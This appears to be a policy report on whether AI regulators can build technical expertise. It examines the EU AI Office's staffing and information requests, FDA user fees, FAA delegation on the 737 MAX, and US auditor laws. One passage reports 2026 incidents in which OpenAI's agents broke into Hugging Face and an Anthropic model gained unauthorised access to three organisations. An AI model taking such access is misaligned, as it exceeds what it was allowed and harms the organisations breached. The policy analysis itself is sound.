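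The Commission seems to have missed that target. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, answered that the Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). So the Office took about two years to reach its originally planned size, and the safety unit has more than 20 people with technical backgrounds.

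Only about half of the Office's staff work on enforcing the Act. Most of the others are in units for robotics, innovation policy, health and "AI for societal good". Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported at the end of July 2026 that the two relevant units, compliance and AI safety, had 71 people in total.

| Date | Staff | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
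| May 2024 | More than 140 | Plan for the whole Office |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | Whole Office |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office |
| End of 2025 | About 160 | Plan for the whole Office |
| 2026, after the Mythos announcement | More than 140 | Whole Office, with over 40 in AI safety |
| July 2026 | 71 | Compliance and AI safety units |
| End of 2027 | About 111 | The same two units, if the Commission fills every planned post and nobody leaves |

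Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that these two units needed at least 200 people. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Virkkunen had promised 200 staff to the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the European Business Review pointed out in an opinion piece. Even with its new posts, the AI Office would be well below all three figures.

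For comparison, AISI said in August 2025 that it had about 250 people, around 90 of them technical, which suggests that The New York Times's later count of 100 covered only its specialists. At a dozen people for each danger, a full test of one model for hacking, biology and autonomy would take 36 people, or nearly all of the AI Office's safety unit. The Office can manage with fewer people than a licensing agency because it can choose which models to examine, but it probably can't examine two models thoroughly at once.

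Recent amendments to the Act have added to the Office's workload by making it the sole supervisor of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Christoph expects this to strain the Office's resources further. The same two units have to check copyright policies and training data summaries as well as check models for dangerous abilities.

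### One-year contracts

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 31 July 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are probably the "approximately 40" posts listed in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). If so, the new team does not exist yet. The Commission expected to fill the posts during 2027 but reserved the right to postpone or cancel them because the EU had not agreed its budget for that year.

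The recruits will be contract agents, a class of temporary EU staff. Their first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total. Technology specialists, lawyers and operations staff would join in function group IV, the higher of the two grades on offer, and paralegals in group III. The Commission does not say how many of the 40 recruits will be technical. Its list of the specialists it wants is good, and includes people who can evaluate models, assess their ability to carry out attacks, secure their weights and audit developers.

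Applicants must be EU citizens with a working knowledge of a second EU language, and must pass the same computer-based multiple-choice test that the Commission sets for its other contract staff. Applications closed on 8 September 2026, and the Commission keeps the applicants' names in a database that it consults when a vacancy comes up. A machine-learning engineer who applied on the last day might therefore wait from four months to more than a year to start work, whereas AISI's recruits expected to start within about a week.

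The Office's earlier job adverts offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer. EU staff pay little tax, so they keep more of this than most employees would. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI specialists can earn. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales. AISI, by contrast, can pay its specialists well above ordinary civil service rates.

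The Office also loses candidates because it hires slowly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some took other jobs while they waited. The citizenship rule excludes most of the world's AI researchers. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that the European pool was very small and that many of its best people had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The Commission also tries informally to balance nationalities.

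The search for a lead scientific adviser shows how long hiring can take. Applications closed in December 2024. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported the following May that the Commission had received dozens of applications but had not filled the post. That autumn it was still vacant, and the safety unit had no head. The Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, by the end of July 2026, almost a year after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

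The Office has hired some good people anyway. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and it also hired Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. But at least two people moved from the Office to AISI in 2025. They left a regulator with legal powers for an institute that can only ask for cooperation, which suggests that legal powers alone are not a great attraction.

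### Expertise from outside

The Office buys some of the skills it lacks. In July 2025 it offered €9 million for outside help with monitoring the systemic risks of general-purpose models (Werner 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). The European Commission says one part of its AI safety tender was for evaluating AI agents. Contractors can build tests without passing the Commission's exam or moving to Brussels, and they can be paid at market rates. At the Institute for Progress's US figure of about $454,000 per person per year, €9 million would pay for about 23 people for a year. That would roughly double the safety unit's technical staff, but the contractors may take their knowledge with them when they leave unless the Office's own staff work beside them.

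The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which held its first meeting in mid-2026. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" that a model may pose a systemic risk. Officials can then evaluate the model without first finding the developer's documents inadequate. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work. Its members follow the field professionally and may well notice a dangerous model before an official does, but they have other jobs, and the Office would still have to do or commission the testing after an alert.

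For an evaluation, the Commission can appoint panel members directly or choose other experts through an open call, a standing list or a procurement procedure. It has to consider any owners, managers, staff or money an expert shares with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. It must also check the expert's security arrangements, and the developer may object to the choice. The rules are sensible, but they will often cast doubt on the people with the most experience. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, for example, learned to test frontier models by working with developers. Christoph thought the pool of qualified independent evaluators was even thinner than the Office's own staff.

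The AI Office can also get information from insiders. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which a developer's engineers and contractors can report problems anonymously and answer follow-up questions. An engineer's tip could save a small team weeks of investigating the wrong thing. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also file complaints about its developer.

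Developers, though, are responsible for most of the testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how they can meet their duties under the Act. Developers that sign it agree to assess their own models, reduce the risks and report to the Office. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it meets its duties in some other way. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but Meta had not.

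The Commission has said it will trust the code's signatories more and send other developers more requests for information. This saves officials' time but could direct their attention to the wrong companies. Signatories developed most of the strongest models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed before their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

Under the code, the Office's main job is to judge other people's tests. Its officials must be able to tell from a report whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that a regulator needs people who understand how developers train and deploy models so that it can apply pressure in the right places.

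### The first requests for information

The Office used its powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on the 26th, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company need not reply to such a letter about an AI system, but a developer that ignores one about a general-purpose model risks a fine.

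One set went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. These mainly concern copyright and transparency, and officials can see whether a summary is missing without knowing much about machine learning.

The other set dealt with safety and went to developers of some of the most advanced models, which the Commission has not named in full. According to Nemko Digital, the Office asked how developers protect a model against theft by people or by other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. AISI and METR have complained about much the same things, which suggests that whoever drafted the questions knew where the weak points were.

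In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Euronews linked these to two incidents that summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that the Office had first found the documents both companies volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, presumably because they happened during testing and not in a product on sale in Europe. If it doesn't, the Office would have no power over some of the events that most worry AISI.

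The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. By early December there was no public evidence that the Commission had opened a formal investigation, fined a developer, or restricted a model, or that the Office had itself evaluated a model under its new powers. The Office may have begun an evaluation privately, but in September the Commission was still working on its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which summarises a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission would not discuss which models it might test there.

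### Whether the powers bring expertise

One view is that a regulator learns by using its powers. It sees documents that outsiders don't, its staff get better at reading them, and the work attracts money and recruits. The European Commission says that developers have been giving the Office information and holding technical talks with it since August 2025, a year before the Office could compel them. The Commission treats those talks as its "first tool of choice" and plans to intensify them. Stein and colleagues' account of older regulators gives this view some support.

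Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the Office, wrote that the August requests showed the Office "has done its homework". He saw how the Office dealt with developers before and after it gained its powers, so he is well placed to judge. But his firm also sells help with such requests, so it has little to gain from describing them as easy to answer.

Enforcement of the Digital Services Act is a more useful precedent. Its main duties for the largest platforms applied from August 2023, and Christoph recalls that within months the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks the proceedings made platforms take the law more seriously. However, that team had more staff and brought years of experience enforcing competition law.

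Sceptics think an understaffed regulator will only check that the paperwork is in order. Christoph warned that the EU could end up with documents that satisfy the law but provide no safety information anyone can act on. Uuk called the slow hiring "concerning". Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. Corrective orders would demand more of the Office's staff than fines for missing documents, because officials would have to say what was wrong with a model and judge whether the developer had fixed it.

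Europe would not be unusual if the sceptics were right. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) examined the public record of 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance.

The evidence so far fits the sceptical view better, though four months is a short time to judge by. The Office has asked good questions, and its staff read OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents closely enough to find them inadequate. But both companies had already disclosed the incidents, so this shows only that the Office can follow up a known problem. It has not yet shown that it can find one that a developer missed or left out.

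Access to Mythos Preview is also some evidence against the first view. AISI tested the model in spring 2026 without any legal powers, when the EU was not known to have access. But the Office's power to demand access to a model only took effect four months later. Now that the Office has that power, Anthropic would find it much harder to refuse the Office than to deny AISI access, at least for a model on sale in Europe.

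The Office's legal powers don't change the citizenship rule, the pay scale or the one-year contracts, which come from the EU's general staff rules. The Commission could ask for exceptions, as AISI did in Britain, or spend more on contractors. The 60 panel members need no further selection procedure, so the Commission could also appoint a few of them to examine one model now, before any of the 2027 recruits arrive.

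## How drug and aircraft regulators gained and lost expertise

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses aircraft, have had decades to work on the problem that the AI Office has just taken on. Both examine products made by companies that can pay scientists and engineers more than the government does. The FDA used drug companies' money to hire much of the expertise it lacked. The FAA relied on manufacturers' employees to do most of the checking. After two crashes, investigators found that FAA engineers had not understood an important part of an aircraft they had approved.

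### The drug regulator before 1992

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid medicine for strep throat after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. It killed more than 100 people before the FDA, which sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, could recover what was left, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license AI models much as the FAA licenses aircraft. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence that a new drug was safe. A company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

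Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly in other countries. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA got 180 days to decide, and its silence no longer counted as approval.

Companies must give the FDA their data before they can sell a drug, so the agency's scientists learned a lot from seeing the industry's best evidence, and its mistakes, in one application after another. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* says the FDA built its expertise through this contact at the point of approval, which agrees with what Stein and colleagues found in other industries.

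But the FDA had too few reviewers for the work. From 1985 to 1992, a new drug took an average of about 31 months to win approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*. Approval times usually include the months a company spends answering questions or running extra trials, so the FDA did not cause all of that delay.

### What the drug companies paid for

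The FDA had long doubted that it should charge the companies it regulates. Woodcock and Junod, in a history of the fees, mention a detailed FDA study of 1983 that repeated the agency's many concerns about whether charging was wise or workable. Congress introduced fees anyway in 1992, in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The law set up an exchange, which Congress's auditors describe in GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002):

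1. Companies pay the FDA. Most owe a fee with each application, and they generally owe more every year for each factory and each marketed drug that has no generic version.
2. The FDA spends the money only on reviewing drugs, and has used it mainly to hire reviewers.
3. Congress keeps paying as well. The FDA can collect fees only if it spends at least as much of its ordinary budget on drug review as it did in a base year, adjusted for inflation.
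4. The FDA accepts deadlines. It promised to finish reviewing 90 per cent of standard applications within 12 months, and when Congress renewed the law in 1997 the target began to fall to 10 months.

The law expires every five years, so the FDA and the industry have to keep renegotiating it. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the agency to meet the deadlines, but the Harvard News Office (2008) says the agency faced funding cuts if it missed the 90 per cent target. Fees paid for half of its reviewers, so it had good reason to take the threat of cuts seriously.

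FDA's white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* credits the fees with ending slow and unpredictable reviews without lowering the agency's standards. The table combines the paper's staff figures with those from GAO and the Congressional Research Service.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time drug review staff | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000), 2,503 (2004) |
| Share of review spending that fees covered | 7% (1993) | Nearly 50% (2001) |
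| Average approval time, all new drugs | 31.3 months (1985–92) | 20.8 months (1993–96) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs with a new active ingredient | 13 months (1998) | 20 months (2001) |
| Standard applications approved at the first attempt | 54% (1998) | 37% (2001) |

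The number of reviewers rose by 84 per cent in eight years, and the typical approval time for standard drugs fell by almost half. This is the report's best example of a government body getting funding for scarce specialists and keeping it for more than a few years.

The last two rows reflect less well on the FDA. It could meet a deadline without reaching a final decision by sending the company an "approvable" letter that listed the problems to fix. The company would then apply again and start a new review period. Both the agency and the industry acknowledged that the deadlines were causing more rounds of review, so the agency may have looked faster than it was. Approval also slowed after 1998 for drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States, which are the drugs most like a new frontier model.

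### What the deadlines cost the reviewers

When Congress renewed the law in 1997, the FDA also promised to give companies more advice while they were still testing their drugs. It had to schedule major meetings within 60 days of a request, for example, and evaluate certain trial designs within 45. By 2001 companies were requesting almost 1,500 meetings a year. A typical meeting during clinical testing involved 17 reviewers from six disciplines, and reviewers told GAO that a comprehensive meeting took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time. The higher figure is about a third of a 1,600-hour working year.

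FDA reviewers gave up training to make time for other work. The agency wanted them to spend about 20 days a year learning, publishing and mentoring, half of what it thought other scientific agencies expected. Reviewers in the centre for biologics, which handles products such as gene therapies, spent about 12. Drug companies noticed the effect. In one survey, the share who said that reviewers' lack of expertise held up approvals rose from 17 per cent in 1995 to 27 per cent in the latest round.

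Reviewers were also leaving, often for the companies whose applications they had reviewed. From 1998 to 2000 the FDA lost 14.1 per cent of its mathematical statisticians a year, compared with 3.7 per cent at the National Institutes of Health and 3.9 per cent at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. At those rates, about 47 per cent of the FDA's statisticians would have remained after five years, compared with more than 80 per cent at the other two agencies. The FDA responded by giving about 250 reviewers retention allowances of up to 10 per cent of basic pay, which would not have come close to what industry could offer.

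Cuts elsewhere in the FDA also helped pay for the new reviewers. Total staff hardly changed between 1992 and 2000, but the number working on anything other than drug review fell from 7,736 to 6,571. Congress had not fully funded pay rises, and the fee law prevented the FDA from taking the shortfall out of drug review, so it cut other work and inspected fewer medical device factories. An agency that charged fees to license frontier models could expect similar cuts to any open-ended safety research it did, of the kind AISI does now.

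### Whether faster reviews let in dangerous drugs

The simplest test is to count how many of the drugs the FDA approved were later withdrawn for safety reasons. GAO did this for drugs with new active ingredients. Of the 193 approved in the eight years before the fees, 6 were withdrawn (3.1 per cent). Of the 259 approved in the following eight years, 9 were withdrawn (3.5 per cent), about one more than there would have been at the old rate.

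GAO also compared four-year periods and found that the withdrawal rate rose from 1.6 per cent for 1993–96 to 5.3 per cent for 1997–2000, after the tighter goals came in. The FDA objected that a few withdrawals could swing these figures, which is fair, especially since the rate had been 4.4 per cent in 1985–88, when there were no fees. Withdrawals are also a poor measure of the FDA's mistakes, since some drugs were withdrawn because doctors had prescribed them wrongly or because a safer alternative had appeared.

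Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and his colleagues compared drugs the FDA had approved just before a review deadline with those it had approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline were 5.5 times more likely to be withdrawn and 4.4 times more likely to get a severe "black box" warning, according to Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008). The FDA disputed the analysis and prepared a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* In a later, more detailed paper, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals were concentrated before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems.

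The riskiest drugs may take longer to review and so still be under review when the deadline arrives, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody had rushed. The pile-up itself is harder to explain without the deadlines, because reviewers would otherwise have no reason to finish so many drugs in the same few weeks. The deadlines probably did some harm, but GAO's comparison of the two eight-year periods suggests that it was too small to cancel out the benefit of having many more reviewers.

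The same law introduced fees, which gave the FDA more people to examine each drug, and deadlines, which limited how long they could take. For AI, Congress could in principle adopt the fees without the deadlines, although companies that pay for a review will want some assurance about when it will end.

### Higher pay, then fewer staff

Fees increased the number of reviewers more than their salaries. Congress didn't address pay until the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, 24 years after the fees and 54 years after it required proof that drugs worked. The Act let the FDA appoint outstanding scientific and technical staff outside the normal hiring rules and pay them up to $400,000, the president's salary and about twice the cap on the ordinary federal pay scale. This removed a legal obstacle that a testing centre like CAISI still faces, though the Act doesn't guarantee the FDA enough money to pay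 many people that much.

An agency can lose expertise much faster than it gains it. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, announced it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's full-time jobs. The department said it would spare reviewers and inspectors. Peter Marks, who had run the biologics centre since 2016, resigned under pressure the same week.

The fee law gave the government a reason to spare the reviewers, since the FDA loses its right to collect fees if its own spending on drug review falls too far. But reviewers still depend on colleagues who write policy, manage projects and run the laboratories. Fees protect an agency better against a Congress that won't fund it than against an administration that wants to shrink it. A scientist deciding whether to leave industry for the FDA would notice that the government could cut thousands of posts in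 a day. Higher pay could not have prevented those cuts, or the removal of CAISI's director after four days.

### Why Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

An aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval, called a type certificate, before it can sell a new model. The company proposes a design, agrees with the FAA on how to show that the design meets the safety rules, and runs the ground and flight tests. The FAA then decides whether the evidence is good enough.

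For more than 50 years the FAA has delegated part of the decision to certify an aircraft to people outside government, because it has never had enough engineers to check everything and a manufacturer's employees know their own aircraft better than any official could. It delegated more as aircraft grew more complex. Other countries' regulators do the same, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff.

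The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act for it, who often worked for the manufacturer but dealt regularly with an FAA official. In 2005 it began authorising whole companies instead. An experienced company now picks which of its employees act for the FAA, with little involvement from the agency, and its managers pass on the information they think the FAA needs. The FAA meant to hand over routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

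The delegates represent the government, but the company pays them, supervises them and decides whether to promote them. In November 2016, 39 per cent of Boeing's delegates who answered an internal survey said they had experienced "undue pressure".

### What the FAA's engineers did not know

The 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines, which changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS to compensate by pushing the nose down in certain conditions. The software could act on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing the 346 people on board.

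The FAA originally delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, including safety documents on MCAS that it had at first kept for its own staff. Aviation authorities from several countries reviewed the certification in 2019 and found that the FAA could not independently judge Boeing's work on MCAS. They thought that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have spotted that the software could overpower the other flight controls.

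The same reviewers counted the staff of the FAA office that oversees Boeing:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | About 1,500 |
| FAA staff overseeing them | 45 |
| Engineers among those staff | 24 |
| Senior engineers | 6 |

Delegates outnumbered FAA engineers by more than 60 to one. The ratio was about the same by the count of the Transportation Department's inspector general, who found 42 staff and 23 engineers. Only two technical staff covered each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some were new and had little experience of certification. The inspector general had already warned in 2015 that the FAA had no good way to work out how many people the job needed, and that its overseers were mostly finding paperwork errors.

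But the FAA's engineers also lacked information that more experience would not have given them. Boeing's procedures made it difficult for delegates to raise concerns directly with the FAA. In several cases, delegates reported a problem inside the company but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety, which kept it from closer scrutiny, Good Morning America reported from the committee's findings. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

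In February 2017, a month before the approval, unions representing FAA staff warned the agency that its plan to do less checking during certification and more auditing afterwards was unlikely to catch unsafe designs. Accident investigators had already blamed the 787's 2013 battery fires on both Boeing's incomplete safety analysis and the FAA's failure to notice the gap. Years of delegation seem to have made the FAA worse at judging the work it had delegated. An agency that learns to do audits and then hands some of them over, as Stein and colleagues suggest, can lose the skill in the same way.

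### The argument over the MAX and the 2020 law

Many people in aviation thought the committee's conclusions were too harsh. An expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary found the certification process effective, and Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, said this disproved the claim that the system was broken, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. Peter DeFazio, the committee's Democratic chairman, responded to the panel by saying that "346 people died because the system failed". Like Graves, Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied that the system was broken, but he accepted that it could improve.

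The safety record of American airlines is a poor measure of how well the FAA certifies aircraft. The airlines lost one passenger between 2010 and 2018, on more than 10 million flights a year, and *Certified Safe* cites similar figures as evidence that the agency's process works. But these figures also reflect pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, and they exclude the passengers killed in both MAX crashes, because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft that the FAA had wrongly approved. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's own certification staff, 54 per cent said the agency did not delegate appropriately, and 56 per cent thought outsiders had too much influence on it.

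Both sides could be partly right. Delegation probably works well for the thousands of familiar parts in an aircraft, where the rules are old and the failures are well known, but it failed on new software that Boeing had presented as a modest change.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which restored the FAA's power to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and allows penalties if their managers interfere with these delegates. Boeing had not clearly broken any rule by leaving the FAA uninformed about MCAS, and the disclosure requirement addresses that gap. The delegates are still paid by the manufacturers, however, and the FAA still needs enough experienced engineers to understand what the manufacturers disclose.

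### What an AI agency could copy

Drug laws give companies a reason to produce good evidence, because they can't sell a drug without it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with AI, where rich companies can treat fines as an ordinary annual expense. A licensing law would give AI developers the same incentive. It would also shift some of the work to them, as drug companies run their own clinical trials. The FDA discusses a trial's design beforehand, inspects how the company carries it out, and spends most of its review time reading the results.

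*Certified Safe* applies this to AI, mostly following the FAA's approach. A developer would apply for permission before training a model above a threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator would write requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check them and set conditions for the model's use. This schedule would make use of the training period, when the regulator could not yet test the finished model.

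Developers could also easily afford the fees. Giving every launch a six-week test would take 252 testers, who would cost about $114 million a year at the Institute for Progress's figure of $454,000 each. At this autumn's pace of about 60 launches a year, that comes to $1.9 million per launch. According to *Certified Safe*, the most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train in 2024, so the fee would add less than 2 per cent to the cost of training one.

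From 1998 to 2002 the FDA collected $57 million less in fees than it had expected, because companies submitted fewer applications. An AI agency would depend on perhaps five large developers, so losing one could remove a fifth of its income. An annual charge on each developer would be steadier than a fee for each launch, and would give the agency less reason to want launches. The law should also let officials extend a review when they find a problem, without putting the agency's funding at risk.

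The MAX also shows why an AI agency should not let developers decide which of their models are minor updates. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to describe MCAS as a small change, and a developer facing a six-week test would have similar reasons to call a new model a routine improvement. The agency should also be able to talk to the developer's engineers without going through their managers. If private auditors ran the tests instead of the developer's staff, the developer would no longer be the testers' employer, but it might still have financial influence over them.

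### Where drugs and aircraft are easier

A drug company applies to sell a product for a stated use. Before the trial starts, it agrees with the FDA on how many patients to enrol and on an endpoint, such as how many patients survive for five years. The FDA can then weigh the benefit against the risk for those patients. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model*, scientists have argued for decades about what to measure in drug trials, but AI is harder still, because a system that works under controlled conditions may fail in the real world. A frontier model has no single intended use or fixed group of users. An agency could set an endpoint for one danger, such as completing a simulated attack on a company network, but the result would be little help in judging biological dangers.

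Drug regulators also have more time. A standard application gets about ten months of review, after years of trials, and the drug under review is the same one the company tested. An AI agency would have weeks, and the developer might change the model during that time. But computers can run thousands of test attempts overnight, whereas patients take years to get better or worse.

Trials also deal badly with rare harms, even with settled methods. Suppose a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000 and a trial enrols 3,000 people. The chance that the trial will see even one case is

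1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

The FDA accepts that some problems will appear only after a drug is approved, and it watches for them. Doctors report most of the serious ones within two or three years. This works because side effects occur more or less at random among patients, and the regulator can pull the drug after the first cluster of cases. Dangerous uses of an AI model would not be random. If one user in 10,000 found a way to get help with a weapon, he could use it again and tell others, and a single success might cause the disaster the licence was meant to prevent.

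Aircraft are a closer match in one way, since engineers test for failures in advance and don't accept a few crashes in exchange for benefits. But engineers understand why most aircraft parts fail, and they have decades of rules to test against. *Certified Safe* lists the lack of such rules for AI models among the main obstacles to its proposal. It says nobody has yet written a specific and comprehensive list of requirements for releasing a model, or designed reliable experiments to show that a model meets them, and it urges work on both before a licensing law takes effect.

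The FAA's original rule was to delegate work it understood well and keep work that was new. Under that rule, an agency evaluating frontier AI models could delegate very little. It would have to do much of the difficult testing itself in its early years, without anything close to the FDA's experience or its 2,500 reviewers.

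## Leaving the testing to licensed auditors

Some American lawmakers want to delegate testing. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws that rely on private auditors to check AI developers, and a bill drafted in the House of Representatives would do the same nationally. Under this approach the agency approves and supervises the auditors but doesn't test models itself.

The idea has academic support. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised the state's governor that third-party evaluations were a key way to make developers more transparent, and suggested legal protection for the evaluators. They also noted the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, which makes it hard to say what a competent auditor should do.

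### From approval to a bad finding

An auditing scheme has five steps, and lawmakers have to make a choice at each.

1. A government body approves the auditors. It decides what staff and methods they need, and when to withdraw its approval.
2. Someone picks an auditor for each developer and pays for the work. Usually the developer does both, but the agency could assign the auditor or pay it from a common fund.
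3. The auditor examines the developer. It may only read documents and interview staff, or it may also test the models.
4. The auditor writes a report. The law settles who receives it and who may black out parts of it.
5. Someone acts on a bad finding, or nobody has to. The consequence could be bad publicity, a fine or a ban on release.

The American versions differ at almost every step.

| | California | Illinois | House draft | White House accord |
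|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Two laws, signed September 2026 | Law, signed July 2026 | None, a draft for comment | None, voluntary |
| Who approves auditors | Government Operations Agency | Nobody, though the law sets conditions | CAISI | Nobody |
| Must a developer hire one? | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes, for audits twice a year | No |
| Who chooses and pays | Developer | Developer | Developer, from CAISI's licensed auditors | Not settled |
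| Who receives the findings | Developer | Developer, then the state and the public in redacted form | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in | Not settled |
| Main penalty | Auditor loses its approval or registration | Developer pays up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Developer pays up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety-framework rules | None |

A scheme that replaced a licensing agency's own testing would need auditors who test models and someone with the power to stop a release. The House draft comes closest to this. Its auditors would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level, and attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction against a developer that broke the rules on safety frameworks.

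### What each law requires

California's main law is SB 813 (signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating approved auditors, which the law calls "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their technical staff, methods and conflicts of interest, and must set up procedures for suspending them. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, but one might do so to protect itself in court. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows a recognised standard would count as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

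Each designated auditor must send the state an annual report on its methods and funding, but the report does not have to include the results of any audit. Officials could therefore keep approving an auditor for years without reading any of its audits.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors by 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), unregistered auditors will then be barred from selling a "covered AI audit" in the state. Anyone may report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the register uses the same definition, a test of how well a model can hack may not count as a covered audit.

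Illinois is the only state that requires audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the duty covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Each must publish a safety framework from 2028 and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies with the law. For the smallest company covered, a first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of revenue and a later one at most 0.6 per cent. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent.

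The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that preceded final passage, gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. But the developer may make them read the materials on its premises and forbid them to make copies or take notes. These limits protect trade secrets but make it harder for an auditor to prove later what it saw.

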